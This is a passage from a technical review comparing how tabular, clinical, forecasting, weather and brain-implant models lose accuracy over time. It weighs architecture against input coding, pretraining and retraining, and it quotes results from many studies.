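Most of the improvement is on synthetic data. On one synthetic task, the model was given labelled points from four periods, during which the groups of points moved. It correctly shifted the boundary between the groups for the next three periods, while ordinary TabPFN left its boundary roughly in place. Helli and colleagues note that the synthetic data drifted more on average than the real data, and real changes are more complex and harder to extrapolate.

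On real data, the AUC gain is only 0.002, well within the reported uncertainty of 0.010. The accuracy gain is more convincing. The model's probabilities were also more reliable, with an average calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) of 0.062, compared with 0.083 for the best other method.

The new model was slightly worse on real data from the training period, with an AUC of 0.887 compared with 0.894 for ordinary TabPFN when both received the dates. On later data, its AUC fell by 0.065, while ordinary TabPFN's fell by at least 0.074, since no other method scored above 0.820 on that data. Part of the new model's smaller drop therefore came from its lower starting point, as it did for several of the portrait models.

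This comparison still isolates the effect of an assumption better than most architecture comparisons do. Both models are the same kind of Transformer, trained on the same number of tables. Helli and colleagues also added a different encoding of the date but found that it contributed little, so the main difference was the drift in the artificial tables. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore respond quite differently to drift because of what they learned before seeing the data in question.

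### Larger tables and newer versions

TabPFN's main practical limit was table size. Self-attention compares every row with every other, so doubling the rows roughly quadruples the computation. The first TabPFN was meant for tables of up to about 1,000 training rows and 100 columns. According to *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026), which tests TabPFN-3.5, researchers evaluated the second generation on up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Others have since applied TabPFN to many kinds of table, including the kidney-patient records in the next section.

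*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine newer models of this type, including four versions of TabPFN, on several kinds of distribution shift. All nine did worse on the shifted data, with average gaps from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift. Performance on the original data still helped predict performance on the shifted data, as it did for the satellite images.

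Large tables also make retrieval a problem again, because a model that cannot take in every row must choose some of them. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that choosing the most similar rows often selects outdated ones on the TabReD data, as Rubachev and colleagues had suspected. Choosing a more varied set, with no change to the network's architecture, raised the average AUC of the second TabPFN slightly, from 0.904 to 0.909, on the tables it could handle.

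The effect of dataset size can also be mistaken for an effect of time. In *Beyond IID*, TabPFN and similar models at first seemed to do worse than well-tuned older methods on tables split by date. But 57% of those tables had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once the researchers controlled for size, the split by date no longer had a significant effect on how the best of these models ranked. The data and code are public, but several of the researchers also develop TabPFN, so an independent check would be useful.

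## Hospital records: architecture against the way inputs are coded

A hospital's records can change even when its patients and treatments stay the same. In 2008, the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched to new record-keeping software, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model trained before the switch had no training examples of heart rate under the new code.

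Results from this hospital and several others suggest that how inputs are coded affects a model's robustness at least as much as its architecture does. Pretraining also matters, and few studies separate the effects of the three.

### A change of software in intensive care

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied 21,877 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The public version hides the real dates, so earlier studies had split patients into training and test sets at random, but Nestor and colleagues obtained the year of each stay. Their models used the first 24 hours of records to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days.

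They compared logistic regression, a random forest and two recurrent networks. One was an LSTM and the other a GRU-D, which is designed for missing measurements and lets an old value fade towards the average. The inputs came in four codings:

- Raw fields keep each of 181 laboratory results and vital signs under its own software code.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the raw fields into 68 combinations.
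- Automatic grouping matches fields by the medical terms in their descriptions.
- Clinical concepts are 68 groups that experts drew up by hand, so that both heart-rate codes feed the same input.

The researchers trained the models either once on data from 2001–2002, every year on the previous year's data, or every year on all earlier data. The table shows mortality results for the third method. AUC is the measure that medical papers often call AUROC. The drop is from 2003, the first test year, to the worst later year.

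| Model | Average AUC, raw fields | Average AUC, clinical concepts | Largest drop, raw fields | Largest drop, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Switching from raw fields to clinical concepts reduced the drop in all four models, by 0.09 to 0.23. The drop also differed between models, by up to 0.16 with raw fields and 0.12 with concepts, so the choice of model mattered too. But the order of the models depended on the coding. The random forest had the largest drop with raw fields and the second smallest with concepts.

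Raw fields cause problems for any architecture that gives each code its own input. After the switch, the old fields are empty for every new patient, and the model could not learn what values in the new fields mean because those fields were empty throughout the training data. Retraining helps only once enough patients have records in the new system, and at first the old records far outnumber the new ones.

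Having fewer inputs was not enough to solve the problem. PCA also produced 68 inputs, but it did worse than the raw fields. Automatic grouping somewhat helped logistic regression and GRU-D, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. The experts who drew up the clinical concepts had the advantage of knowing both systems' codes. A hospital could draw up such concepts when it changes software, but not years in advance.

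GRU-D shows some sign of an architecture effect. With raw fields, it began to recover on mortality prediction after about two years of records from the new system. Its largest drop on length of stay was 0.01, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for the other models. Nestor and colleagues suggest that GRU-D's explicit handling of missing values may help. Recurrence alone does not explain the result, because the LSTM is also recurrent but did not recover in the same way. With clinical concepts, the two recurrent networks had the largest drops on mortality prediction.

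A study from Hong Kong suggests that the loss can be small without such a break in the coding. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained CatBoost on single years of records and tested each version on patients from 2018. The AUC for mortality was 0.852 after training on data from 2008 and 0.878 after training on data from 2017. This is only a rough comparison with the Boston results because the hospitals and models differ.

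Translating old diagnosis codes into new ones does not always prevent a loss of accuracy. In October 2015, American hospitals and insurers moved from the ICD-9 codes to the much longer ICD-10 list. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) used insurance claims to predict heart failure and stroke. It converted the old codes with an official mapping and kept only the first three characters of each code, which stand for broad categories. A network trained on patients up to 2013 still lost accuracy quickly between October and December 2015.

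The same study compared six networks with recurrent layers, all trained on records from before the switch. Their PR-AUC scores for predicting heart failure within 90 days ranged only from 0.702 to 0.713 on patients from 2016 onwards. PR-AUC summarises the trade-off between precision and recall. The study does not list each network's score from before the switch, so it can't show which network's performance fell least.

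### The same Transformer with different names for events

The clearest evidence about input coding comes from an experiment that kept the architecture fixed. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) pretrained a Transformer on records from a children's hospital in Toronto. Each record is a sequence of events, such as diagnoses and blood tests, and a frozen text encoder turns each event's description into a list of numbers.

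During pretraining, the descriptions came from a standard medical vocabulary. The researchers then rewrote the same patients' records with the hospital's own names. The records had 19,686 different descriptions in the standard vocabulary and 523,724 with the hospital's names, and only two appeared in both. The table gives the average AUC over 74 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will need a transfusion.

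| Text encoder | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| BioLORD | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3 | 0.881 | 0.840 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| Random numbers for each description | 0.879 | 0.780 |

Even random numbers worked almost as well as a medical text encoder with the original names, because the Transformer could learn what each one stood for. The gap between the best and worst codings grew from 0.005 to 0.068 with the new names. The patients, outcomes, dates and Transformer design were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the gap. A conventional model with a fixed list of codes could not process the renamed records.

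The drop might be larger in practice, because the researchers fitted a new output layer for the renamed records. A hospital could not do this until it had collected enough of them.

Coding seems to matter much less while the names stay the same. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained one Transformer design with eight codings of the same hospital's records and tested it on later admissions. Some codings represented a high glucose result as a single symbol, while others used separate symbols for "glucose" and "high", which the model had to learn to combine. The single symbol did better on 73 of the 74 tasks, but raised AUC by an average of only 0.008. The other two coding choices each changed AUC by about 0.007.

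Neither experiment measures how performance changes over time. Together they suggest that a good coding protects a model mainly against changes in how staff and software record events. It would protect less against a new treatment that changes which patients survive.

### Pretrained encoders as the years pass

Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, followed models over time, using records from Stanford's hospitals. They pretrained a Transformer and a GRU to predict the codes in a patient's record for the next day, then froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its features. For comparison, they trained another logistic regression on count-based features, which indicate the codes that appeared in a patient's record during several periods before the prediction.

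The researchers trained all the models on records from 2009–2012 and tested them on patients from those same years, from 2013–2016, and from 2017–2021. The table shows the published losses in AUC for three of the four tasks.

| Task | Later years | Loss, pretrained Transformer | Loss, count-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 2013–2021, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
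| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

On the first two tasks, the pretrained Transformer started with a higher AUC and also lost less of it. Models that start out better therefore don't always lose more, although they tended to on the school portraits. On readmission, the Transformer lost more AUC, and it had no general advantage even in the training years.

Four tasks from one institution are a small sample, and drift varies widely between medical tasks. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) compared a model trained on the previous year's data with one trained on the current year's data on 1,010 tasks. The older model was clearly worse across the whole population in 9.7% of the tasks, but it was clearly worse for at least one group of patients in 93.0%.

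In the Stanford comparison, the pretrained models also differ from the count-based one in architecture, pretraining and coding all at once. To test the effect of pretraining, Guo and colleagues trained the same network designs from scratch on each task. The pretrained Transformer ranked patients at least as well as the one trained from scratch on every task, in both the training years and later years. Pretraining therefore seems to account for part of the advantage.

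Coding may account for another part. For each diagnosis, the pretrained networks also received the broader categories above it. For a patient with impacted earwax in both ears (H61.23), the network also received H61.2 (impacted earwax) and H61 (other disorders of the external ear). If doctors start to use a new detailed code, the network has still been trained on the broader ones. The description of the count-based features mentions no such categories.

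A fairer comparison would give both models the expanded inputs. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports that a count-based model with this kind of expansion was highly competitive with pretrained models when it could train on all the available data. That study did not test drift, but it shows that simple models can benefit a lot from better inputs.

The comparison between the Transformer and the GRU comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture, since both had the same input coding and pretraining task. Their results over time were similar. A second experiment varied the amount of pretraining data from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients and tested the models on data from 2020–2021. The GRU generally did better than the Transformer with less pretraining data and worse with more.

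Guo and colleagues attribute this to the GRU's stronger inductive bias, which helps when examples are scarce but leaves less to gain from more data. The larger datasets also included more recent years, but this was true for both networks. The result concerns the models' performance in 2020–2021 and does not show that either design loses accuracy more slowly.

Pretraining does not guarantee robustness when the hospital changes too. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a Transformer on the Boston hospital's records. Classifiers built on its features could deteriorate seriously at a hospital in Chicago, though training the whole network further helped.

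### Nineteen years of kidney patients

*Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, a more recent benchmark by Campos, Rocha and colleagues, compares Transformers for tables with decision trees. It uses 9.6 million Brazilian records of 67,267 kidney patients from 1997 to 2015. The manuscript is undated but cites work from 2026. It appears on a website for monographs at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and names no journal or conference.

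The models predicted whether a patient would die in a given year between 2007 and 2015. For each test year, the tree methods were retrained on the previous ten years of data, and the Transformers received labelled examples from the same ten years. The benchmark therefore measures how well regularly updated models perform as the data change, not how quickly a model gets worse without updates.

Campos and colleagues used PR-AUC to measure discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. They measured calibration with calibration error, where lower is better. For risk ranking over two years, they used the concordance index, which is the chance that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. Guessing would score 0.5 on this index.

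| Model | PR-AUC | Calibration error | Concordance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.445 |
| LightGBM | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.425 |
| Random forest | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.377 |
| TabPFN | 0.155 | 0.215 | 0.420 |
| TabICL | 0.165 | 0.263 | 0.542 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.249 | 0.240 | 0.433 |

Drift-Resilient TabPFN has the best discrimination, the random forest the best calibration and TabICL the best risk ranking. The risk-ranking result is doubtful because five of the six models score below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Drift-Resilient TabPFN's year-by-year results also average about 0.56, well above the 0.433 in the paper's summary and slightly above TabICL's score.

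The ranking also depends on the period. Among the models other than Drift-Resilient TabPFN, TabICL had the highest PR-AUC in stable years, at 0.209, while XGBoost scored 0.198. In 2015, when the registry cut off records early, XGBoost led with 0.138, ahead of TabPFN at 0.131 and TabICL at 0.129. These gaps are small, and LightGBM, the other boosted-tree method, scored only 0.101 that year.

The lower scores in 2015 do not show that the models had become worse at telling patients apart, because the PR-AUC of random guessing also fell. It equals the share of patients who die, and recorded deaths fell from about 10% to 4.2%. XGBoost scored roughly twice as high as random guessing before the drop and more than three times as high after it.

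Changing a few inputs could also alter the ranking. Billing rules and record-keeping affected how often medication appeared in the registry, so Campos and colleagues set 11 medication features to zero for all patients in 2015. F1 rose for all five standard models. TabPFN improved most, from 0.141 to 0.201, and moved from third to first among the five, although its architecture and training examples had not changed.

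The way inputs were coded even determined which architectures Campos and colleagues compared. In early tests, networks that process a patient's history as a sequence were sensitive to the zeros used to pad short records. The 2015 records were unusually short, so the researchers replaced each sequence with yearly counts of events and left those networks out.

Other differences make it hard to compare trees with Transformers here. The trees were trained on all the balanced data, while the Transformers received at most about 3,000 examples per class. The 500 input features were also selected using LightGBM, which may favour tree methods. The best tree method, LightGBM, and the best standard Transformer, TabICL, differed by only 0.008 in PR-AUC. TabPFN and its drift-resilient version, both Transformers, differed by 0.094. The drift-resilient version had been trained on artificial tables with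 drift and also received the year of each record. These gaps suggest that pretraining and inputs affected performance more than the choice between trees and attention did.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports an AUC of 0.671 for a Transformer and 0.620 for XGBoost on infections from 2024, but the test set had only 60 cases, too few for a useful comparison.

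These results favour working on how inputs are coded before replacing the network if a hospital expects its software or codes to change. Architecture may still matter, since GRU-D handled missing fields better and the Transformer benefited more from a large pretraining set. But both advantages depended on the data the networks received, and no study here shows that recurrence or attention by itself slows decay. Testing that would require giving recurrent and attention-based networks the same clinical concepts and pretraining data, then tracking their performance for several years without retraining.

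## Forecasting models left without retraining

In forecasting, researchers can set the temporal gap by choosing how long a model goes without retraining. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) varied this interval for ten models that predict retail sales. Models trained once and then used for a year had errors at most about 1% higher than models retrained every week, and several had lower errors.

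A forecasting model receives recent sales as input, so it can follow a change in demand even with old weights. That probably explains part of the result, but demand in these data was also fairly stable. The study gives no clear evidence that recurrent, convolutional and MLP-type networks lose accuracy at different rates.

### How recent inputs can replace retraining

A sales forecaster receives the last few weeks of sales, which are the correct answers to its own earlier predictions, whereas a network that classifies school portraits receives one photograph at a time, which doesn't show how hairstyles have changed since the training cutoff.

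Suppose a shop sold 100 units of a product every week up to the cutoff and 120 every week afterwards. The table shows three fixed rules' forecasts for the following week.

| Weeks of sales at the new level | Always 100 | Average of the last four weeks | Halfway between 100 and that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 102.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
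| 10 | 100 | 120 | 110 |

The first rule stays 20 units too low. The second catches up after four weeks without retraining. The third stays at least 10 units too low, because half of its forecast still comes from the old level of sales.

Recent inputs help less when the relation between past and future sales changes. Suppose the second rule also multiplies its forecast by 1.5 in the week before Christmas, because sales rose 50% that week in the training years. If customers start to shop earlier and sales now rise only 20% that week, the rule forecasts 180 units and the shop sells 144. This change can't be predicted from sales in ordinary weeks.

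### Ten models of retail sales

Zanotti used two sales datasets. M5 contains daily sales of Walmart products in ten American stores from 2011 to 2016, and VN1 contains weekly sales by 46 retailers from 2020 to 2024. The experiments covered 28,298 series from M5 and 15,053 from VN1. Zanotti trained each model on all the series in a dataset at once.

Five of the models were classical: linear regression, random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. They received ready-made summaries of past sales, such as moving averages. The other five were neural networks, which work out such summaries for themselves:

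- The MLP receives recent sales as one list of numbers.
- The recurrent LSTM reads the sales in order.
- The temporal convolutional network (TCN) has filters that skip over some values so that they can reach far into the past.
- NBEATSx is a stack of small MLPs. Each one predicts part of the series, such as its trend or seasonal pattern, and leaves the rest to the next.
- NHITS is a similar stack in which different MLPs handle slow and fast changes.

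The test lasted one year. At every step, each model received the latest sales and predicted the next 28 days for M5 or the next 13 weeks for VN1. The score is the model's error divided by the typical error of a simple forecast that repeats an earlier value, so lower is better.

| Model | M5, retrained weekly | M5, every 30 days | M5, never | VN1, retrained weekly | VN1, every 8 weeks | VN1, never |
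|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 7.564 | 7.550 | 7.560 |
| Random forest | – | – | – | 1.871 | 1.866 | 1.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 1.898 | 1.851 | 1.797 |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 3.540 | 3.743 | 3.561 |
| CatBoost | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 6.384 | 6.051 | 6.156 |
| MLP | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 1.554 | 1.475 | 1.455 |
| LSTM | – | – | – | 1.960 | 1.960 | 1.960 |
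| TCN | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 1.960 | 1.960 | 1.960 |
| NBEATSx | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 1.704 | 1.525 | 1.456 |
| NHITS | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 1.705 | 1.460 | 1.451 |

The retraining interval made no statistically significant difference on M5, but on VN1, retraining less often gave significantly better scores. The VN1 result does not show that older weights are better, because chance differences between networks could also explain it. Each retraining replaces the whole model, so the score for weekly retraining averages over dozens of networks, some of which may have turned out badly. The score for no retraining depends on a single network, which may have been better than usual by chance.

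The scores also average over the whole year, so an unretrained model is only about six months old on average. If its error grew steadily, the increase by the end of the year would be about twice the average increase.

The LSTM and the TCN have the same score at every interval on VN1, so they cannot show whether recurrence or convolution degrades less over time. Two different networks would be unlikely to match so closely if both had learned to use the data well. Zanotti's later results, described below, show that both networks' forecasts barely changed when new sales arrived. The networks may produce nearly the same forecast whatever the input.

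Zanotti also measured how well each model predicted a range of possible sales, which shops need to decide how much spare stock to keep. Without retraining, the error on M5 rose by 4% to 5% for the neural networks and by 2% to 4% for linear regression, XGBoost and LightGBM. On VN1, it rose by about 12% for the LSTM and the TCN and by 5% for the MLP, but fell by 12% to 13% for NBEATSx and NHITS.

These differences probably have more to do with the ranges than with the architectures. Zanotti set the width of each range from the model's errors on held-out data. The LSTM's and TCN's ordinary forecasts did not get worse on VN1, so the likely cause is that the old widths no longer fitted.

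### Old weights with and without new data

The follow-up *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) added 2,557 daily series from M4, a collection that covers finance, industry and other fields. It also included exponential smoothing (ETS), which gives recent values more weight than old ones, and ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past errors. Both are traditional methods that fit each series separately.

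| Model | M4 error, retrained weekly | Every 30 days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 1.606 | 2.035 | 5.449 |
| ARIMA | 1.621 | 2.056 | 5.674 |
| Linear regression | 1.578 | 1.578 | 1.584 |
| MLP | 1.705 | 1.562 | 1.526 |
| TCN | 2.280 | 1.815 | 1.730 |
| NBEATSx | 1.625 | 1.475 | 1.498 |
| NHITS | 1.629 | 1.506 | 1.503 |

Without retraining, the errors of ETS and ARIMA more than tripled, while the error of linear regression hardly changed. Zanotti attributes the difference to linear regression learning from many series at once, but a simpler explanation is that it kept receiving new observations and the other two did not. The study also measured stability, meaning how much the forecast for a given date changes as new data arrive. For ETS and ARIMA without retraining, the change was exactly zero, so these models cannot have used any new observations.

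The comparison therefore shows how much recent inputs help when the level of a series changes. Spiliotis and Petropoulos argued in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (2024) that updating single-series models at every review may be unnecessary. The comparison is compatible with this, because their argument is about choosing a model's form and estimating its parameters again, and a model can receive new data without either.

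The ETS results suggest that demand in M5 changed little. ETS's error rose by less than 5%, from 0.747 to 0.782, even though its forecasts left out up to a year of new sales. M5 is therefore a weak test of any architecture's robustness to drift. Zanotti acknowledges that both studies' conclusions depend on fairly stable data.

M4 is a better test, and the TCN's forecasts did respond to new data there. Neither the TCN nor the three MLP-type networks lost accuracy without retraining, so there is no evidence on M4 that convolution makes a forecaster lose accuracy faster. The LSTM was too slow to include.

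Zanotti recommends retraining about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and says that models for weekly data can usually go up to eight weeks without retraining. This advice balances accuracy against stability, since a shop that has ordered stock based on one forecast may lose money if the next one is very different. The exact intervals are uncertain because Zanotti picked the best of ten for each series after the test, and when the scores are this close, the best one is partly due to chance.

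### Recurrent, convolutional and MLP forecasters on city data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared architectures more directly in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*. They trained forecasters on city data from part of one year, then tested them on later dates in that year and on the same dates a year later. The models included an MLP, an LSTM, WaveNet (a convolutional network) and STID, which is the same MLP with an extra list of learned numbers for each sensor or district. The table shows how much each model's average error changed from the first year to the next, calculated from the published errors.

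| Model | Service requests, New York | Bike hire, Chicago | Traffic flow, California | Pedestrians, Zurich | Traffic speed, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | +23% | +40% | +1% | +9% | −15% |
| LSTM | +24% | +41% | +2% | +20% | −13% |
| WaveNet | +24% | +42% | +2% | +22% | −14% |
| STID | +25% | +47% | +158% | +38% | +33% |

The errors of the MLP, LSTM and WaveNet changed by almost the same proportion on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, pedestrian counts, the MLP's error started higher but rose less, and in the second year it was the lowest of the three, at 36.4 compared with 37.4 for the LSTM and 38.3 for WaveNet. Wang and colleagues ran each model only twice. The second year was 2020 for all of these datasets except traffic flow, so the pandemic could account for much of the change.

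The extra numbers in STID mattered far more than the choice between the three architectures. On traffic flow, they lowered the error in the first year from 16.1 to 14.3 but raised it in the second from 16.2 to 36.8. They store what was typical of each sensor in the training year, and recent inputs cannot update them. In this they resemble the third rule in the sales example, which remained tied to the old level. However, the same pattern could appear if the sensors were numbered differently in the two years.

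Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly switching off some of these numbers during training, so that the network relied on them less. According to the abstract of *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (2023), forecasting models that combine several series to predict each one have a higher capacity but are often less robust to drift than models that treat each series separately.

### Weather models and a warming climate

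Old training data can still influence a weather model's forecasts when its inputs are current. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined two models that predict how the atmosphere will develop from its current state. Pangu-Weather is a Transformer trained on data from 1979 to 2017. FourCastNet represents the weather as a combination of waves around the globe and was trained on data ending in 2015.

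FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather both forecast land temperatures that were too cold on average in the northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Their forecasts most closely resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet was 0.45°C too cold and Pangu-Weather 0.07°C. For the hottest tenth of forecasts, the errors were 0.91°C and 0.34°C. Repeating the weather of nine days earlier gave about the right average temperature.

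The Transformer had the smaller bias, but it had trained on two more recent years. The study does not compare the bias with that in the training years, so it does not show how much developed over time. Both models also started from a different weather dataset than the one they had trained on, which could have introduced another bias.

Wind forecasts in Northern Norway held up better. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of FourCastNet and a graph neural network, GraphCast, at 12 weather stations from 2016 to 2022. The models' training data ended in 2016 and 2017. Over the whole period, their errors were 2.96 and 2.94 metres per second, compared with 2.89 for HRES, a forecast based on physical equations.

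The yearly results leave some doubt. FourCastNet's error exceeded that of HRES by 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second in 2016 and 2017, but by 0.07 to 0.11 in each of the next five years. Chen and colleagues also ran the models on earlier years, back to 2010, and found no significant difference between the training period and later years. Any loss was therefore small. Wind may also have changed less than winter temperature, which would have exposed the models to less drift.

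### How models age over several years

In their simulated deployments, Vela and colleagues followed models for longer than Zanotti did. They divided each model's later error by its error when new. For example, a mean squared error of 4 at first and 6 a year later gives a relative error of 1.5. They found several patterns:

- Some models got worse gradually, and occasionally recovered.
- Others stayed accurate for a long time before their error climbed steeply. The MLP that broke down after a year, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data, followed this pattern.
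- In some cases, the typical error stayed low but the gap between the best and worst runs widened. An average can hide this kind of ageing.
- Some errors rose and fell once a year, even in predictions of flight delays or patients' waiting times less than an hour ahead.

The amount of training data could change the pattern even when the architecture stayed the same. On one weather dataset, an MLP trained on three months of data had much larger yearly swings in error than the same network trained on a full year, probably because three months do not cover every season.

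Vela and colleagues found that most models got worse with age, which seems to contradict Zanotti's results. But they tested models at ages up to half the length of each dataset, or about five years for the longest, whereas Zanotti's models were never more than a year old. Training on a single year of data may also have made Vela's models less robust to change.

Models can age differently even when they forecast similar series. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of server usage forecasts, found that errors rose gradually on some machines but not on others. Zanotti suggests retraining a model only when its error passes a threshold, rather than at a fixed interval for every series. That would work best for gradual ageing, since a model whose error climbs suddenly may already have made serious mistakes by the time the error crosses the threshold.

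## Brain implants and interaction networks: changing one part of a design

Comparing whole architecture families changes many things at once and often produces no consistent winner. Decoders are models that translate brain activity into movements, speech or other outputs. *BCIJelly* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them, including an LSTM and a Transformer, on recordings from the training day and from later days. The best decoder differed between datasets.

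An ablation gives stronger evidence about causes. Researchers remove or replace one component, keep the data and the rest of the model the same, and measure the difference. But to show that a component slows decay, they need scores from both the training period and later periods.

Ablations on brain recordings suggest that a Transformer does better on later days if its design accounts for how the recordings change. In interaction networks, replacing only the attention mechanism greatly improved some predictions, but it is less clear that drift was the original problem.

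### Input channels that change their meaning

A brain implant records electrical activity through an array of electrodes, and a decoder typically receives each channel's spike count over a short interval, such as 20 milliseconds. Electrodes can move slightly, and neurons can come into or go out of range. Suppose that on Monday channel 5 picks up a neuron that fires during rightward movements, and on Friday it picks up a different neuron that fires during leftward movements. A decoder that always gives channel 5 the same weight will push the cursor the wrong way on Friday. This is concept drift, because the same spike counts now correspond to a different movement.

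Attention alone does not prevent drift from reducing accuracy. In *ALIGN* (2026), the error rate of a Transformer that decoded attempted speech rose from 24.9% five days after its last training day to 49.2% after 51 days.

### A recurrent network trained on months of recordings

*Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability* (Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to build a decoder that could withstand such changes. Two monkeys, R and L, moved a cursor using their brain activity. The researchers trained a recurrent network on between 82 and 200 days of recordings, leaving out the last several months, and tested it on later days.

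They compared it with two Kalman filters, which use linear equations to combine each new recording with the previous estimate of the cursor's movement. One filter was trained on the last day before the gap, and the monkeys could not use it at all in 10 of 12 sessions. The other was trained on the same months of data as the network. It worked on some days and failed on others, while the network worked every day.

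The filter trained on months of data helps separate the effect of the network from that of its larger training set. Monkey R hit 105% more targets per minute with the network than with this filter. Monkey L hit 32% more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

A linear filter has trouble using many days of data because it must treat each channel the same way every day. If activity on channel 5 goes with rightward movement on half the training days and leftward movement on the other half, the best single weight may be close to zero. A nonlinear network can use the other channels to determine which relationship applies. Sussillo's network makes this easier because its inputs change the strength of its recurrent connections.

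The researchers also tested different versions of the network on recordings of hand movements. Training on more days improved performance after a gap of several months, and randomly adding or removing spikes during training also helped, but less. Networks trained on many days still did better than linear filters trained on the same days, so both the network and its training data mattered.

These results do not show that recurrence was responsible, because a Kalman filter also carries information from one step to the next. The main differences between the two decoders were nonlinearity and capacity, and Sussillo and colleagues expected other nonlinear decoders to benefit from the same strategy. The network was also more accurate before any drift. On held-out movements from the training days, its r² was 0.81 for monkey R and 0.84 for monkey L, compared with 0.56 and 0.46 for the filter trained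 on the same data.

### SPINT: identifying units by their activity

A more recent decoder drops the assumption that each channel keeps its meaning. Le, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SPINT*, treat the recorded units as an unordered set. A unit is the activity on one channel, which may come from one neuron or several. The model works as follows:

1. On a new day, the implant records a few calibration trials. The model needs the brain activity from these trials but not the movements.
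2. A small network turns each unit's activity into a list of numbers that serves as its identity. It processes each trial separately, averages the results and processes the average again: E = ψ(average of φ(trial)). Here φ and ψ are small MLPs that are the same for every unit and every day.
3. During use, the model adds each unit's identity E to its recent activity X, giving Z = X + E.
4. An attention layer computes a weighted average over all the units, with weights that depend on Z. Further layers turn this average into a predicted movement.

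If two units swap channels, their identities move with them and the weighted average stays the same. Ordinary Transformers add a code for each input's position in the list, whereas SPINT adds a code for how each unit behaves, so it can recognise a familiar neuron on a new channel.

SPINT's weights stay fixed after training, but the calibration trials tell it what has changed, much as recent sales do for a forecaster.

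Le and colleagues also used a method called dynamic channel dropout, which removes a random share of the units, anywhere from none to all, at each training step. This trains the model to cope when units disappear.

### Results on later days

The researchers tested SPINT on three datasets from FALCON, a benchmark that measures how well decoders work on days after their training data was recorded. M1 contains muscle activity from a monkey reaching for objects, M2 contains a monkey's finger movements, and H1 contains a person's attempted arm movements. Each has four to six training days and three to seven later days. The score is R², where 1 is perfect.

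| Decoder | Data used from the new day | M1, training days | M1, later days | M2, training days | M2, later days | H1, training days | H1, later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | None | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LSTM | None | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| NoMAD | Unlabelled | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| SPINT | Unlabelled | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
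| NDT2 (Transformer) | Labelled | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

SPINT had the best scores on later days among the methods that used no labels from those days. Its lead on M2 was small compared with the standard deviation of its scores across days, which was 0.13. NDT2, which also trained on labelled examples from the later days, did better on M2 and H1.

SPINT's score fell by 0.11 on M1, the smallest loss in the table, but by 0.33 on M2, the largest. On M2 it kept 44% of its score, compared with 68% for NDT2. Harder test days explain little of the M2 loss, because an LSTM trained on labelled data from the period it was tested on scored 0.59 on M2's training days and 0.56 on the later ones.

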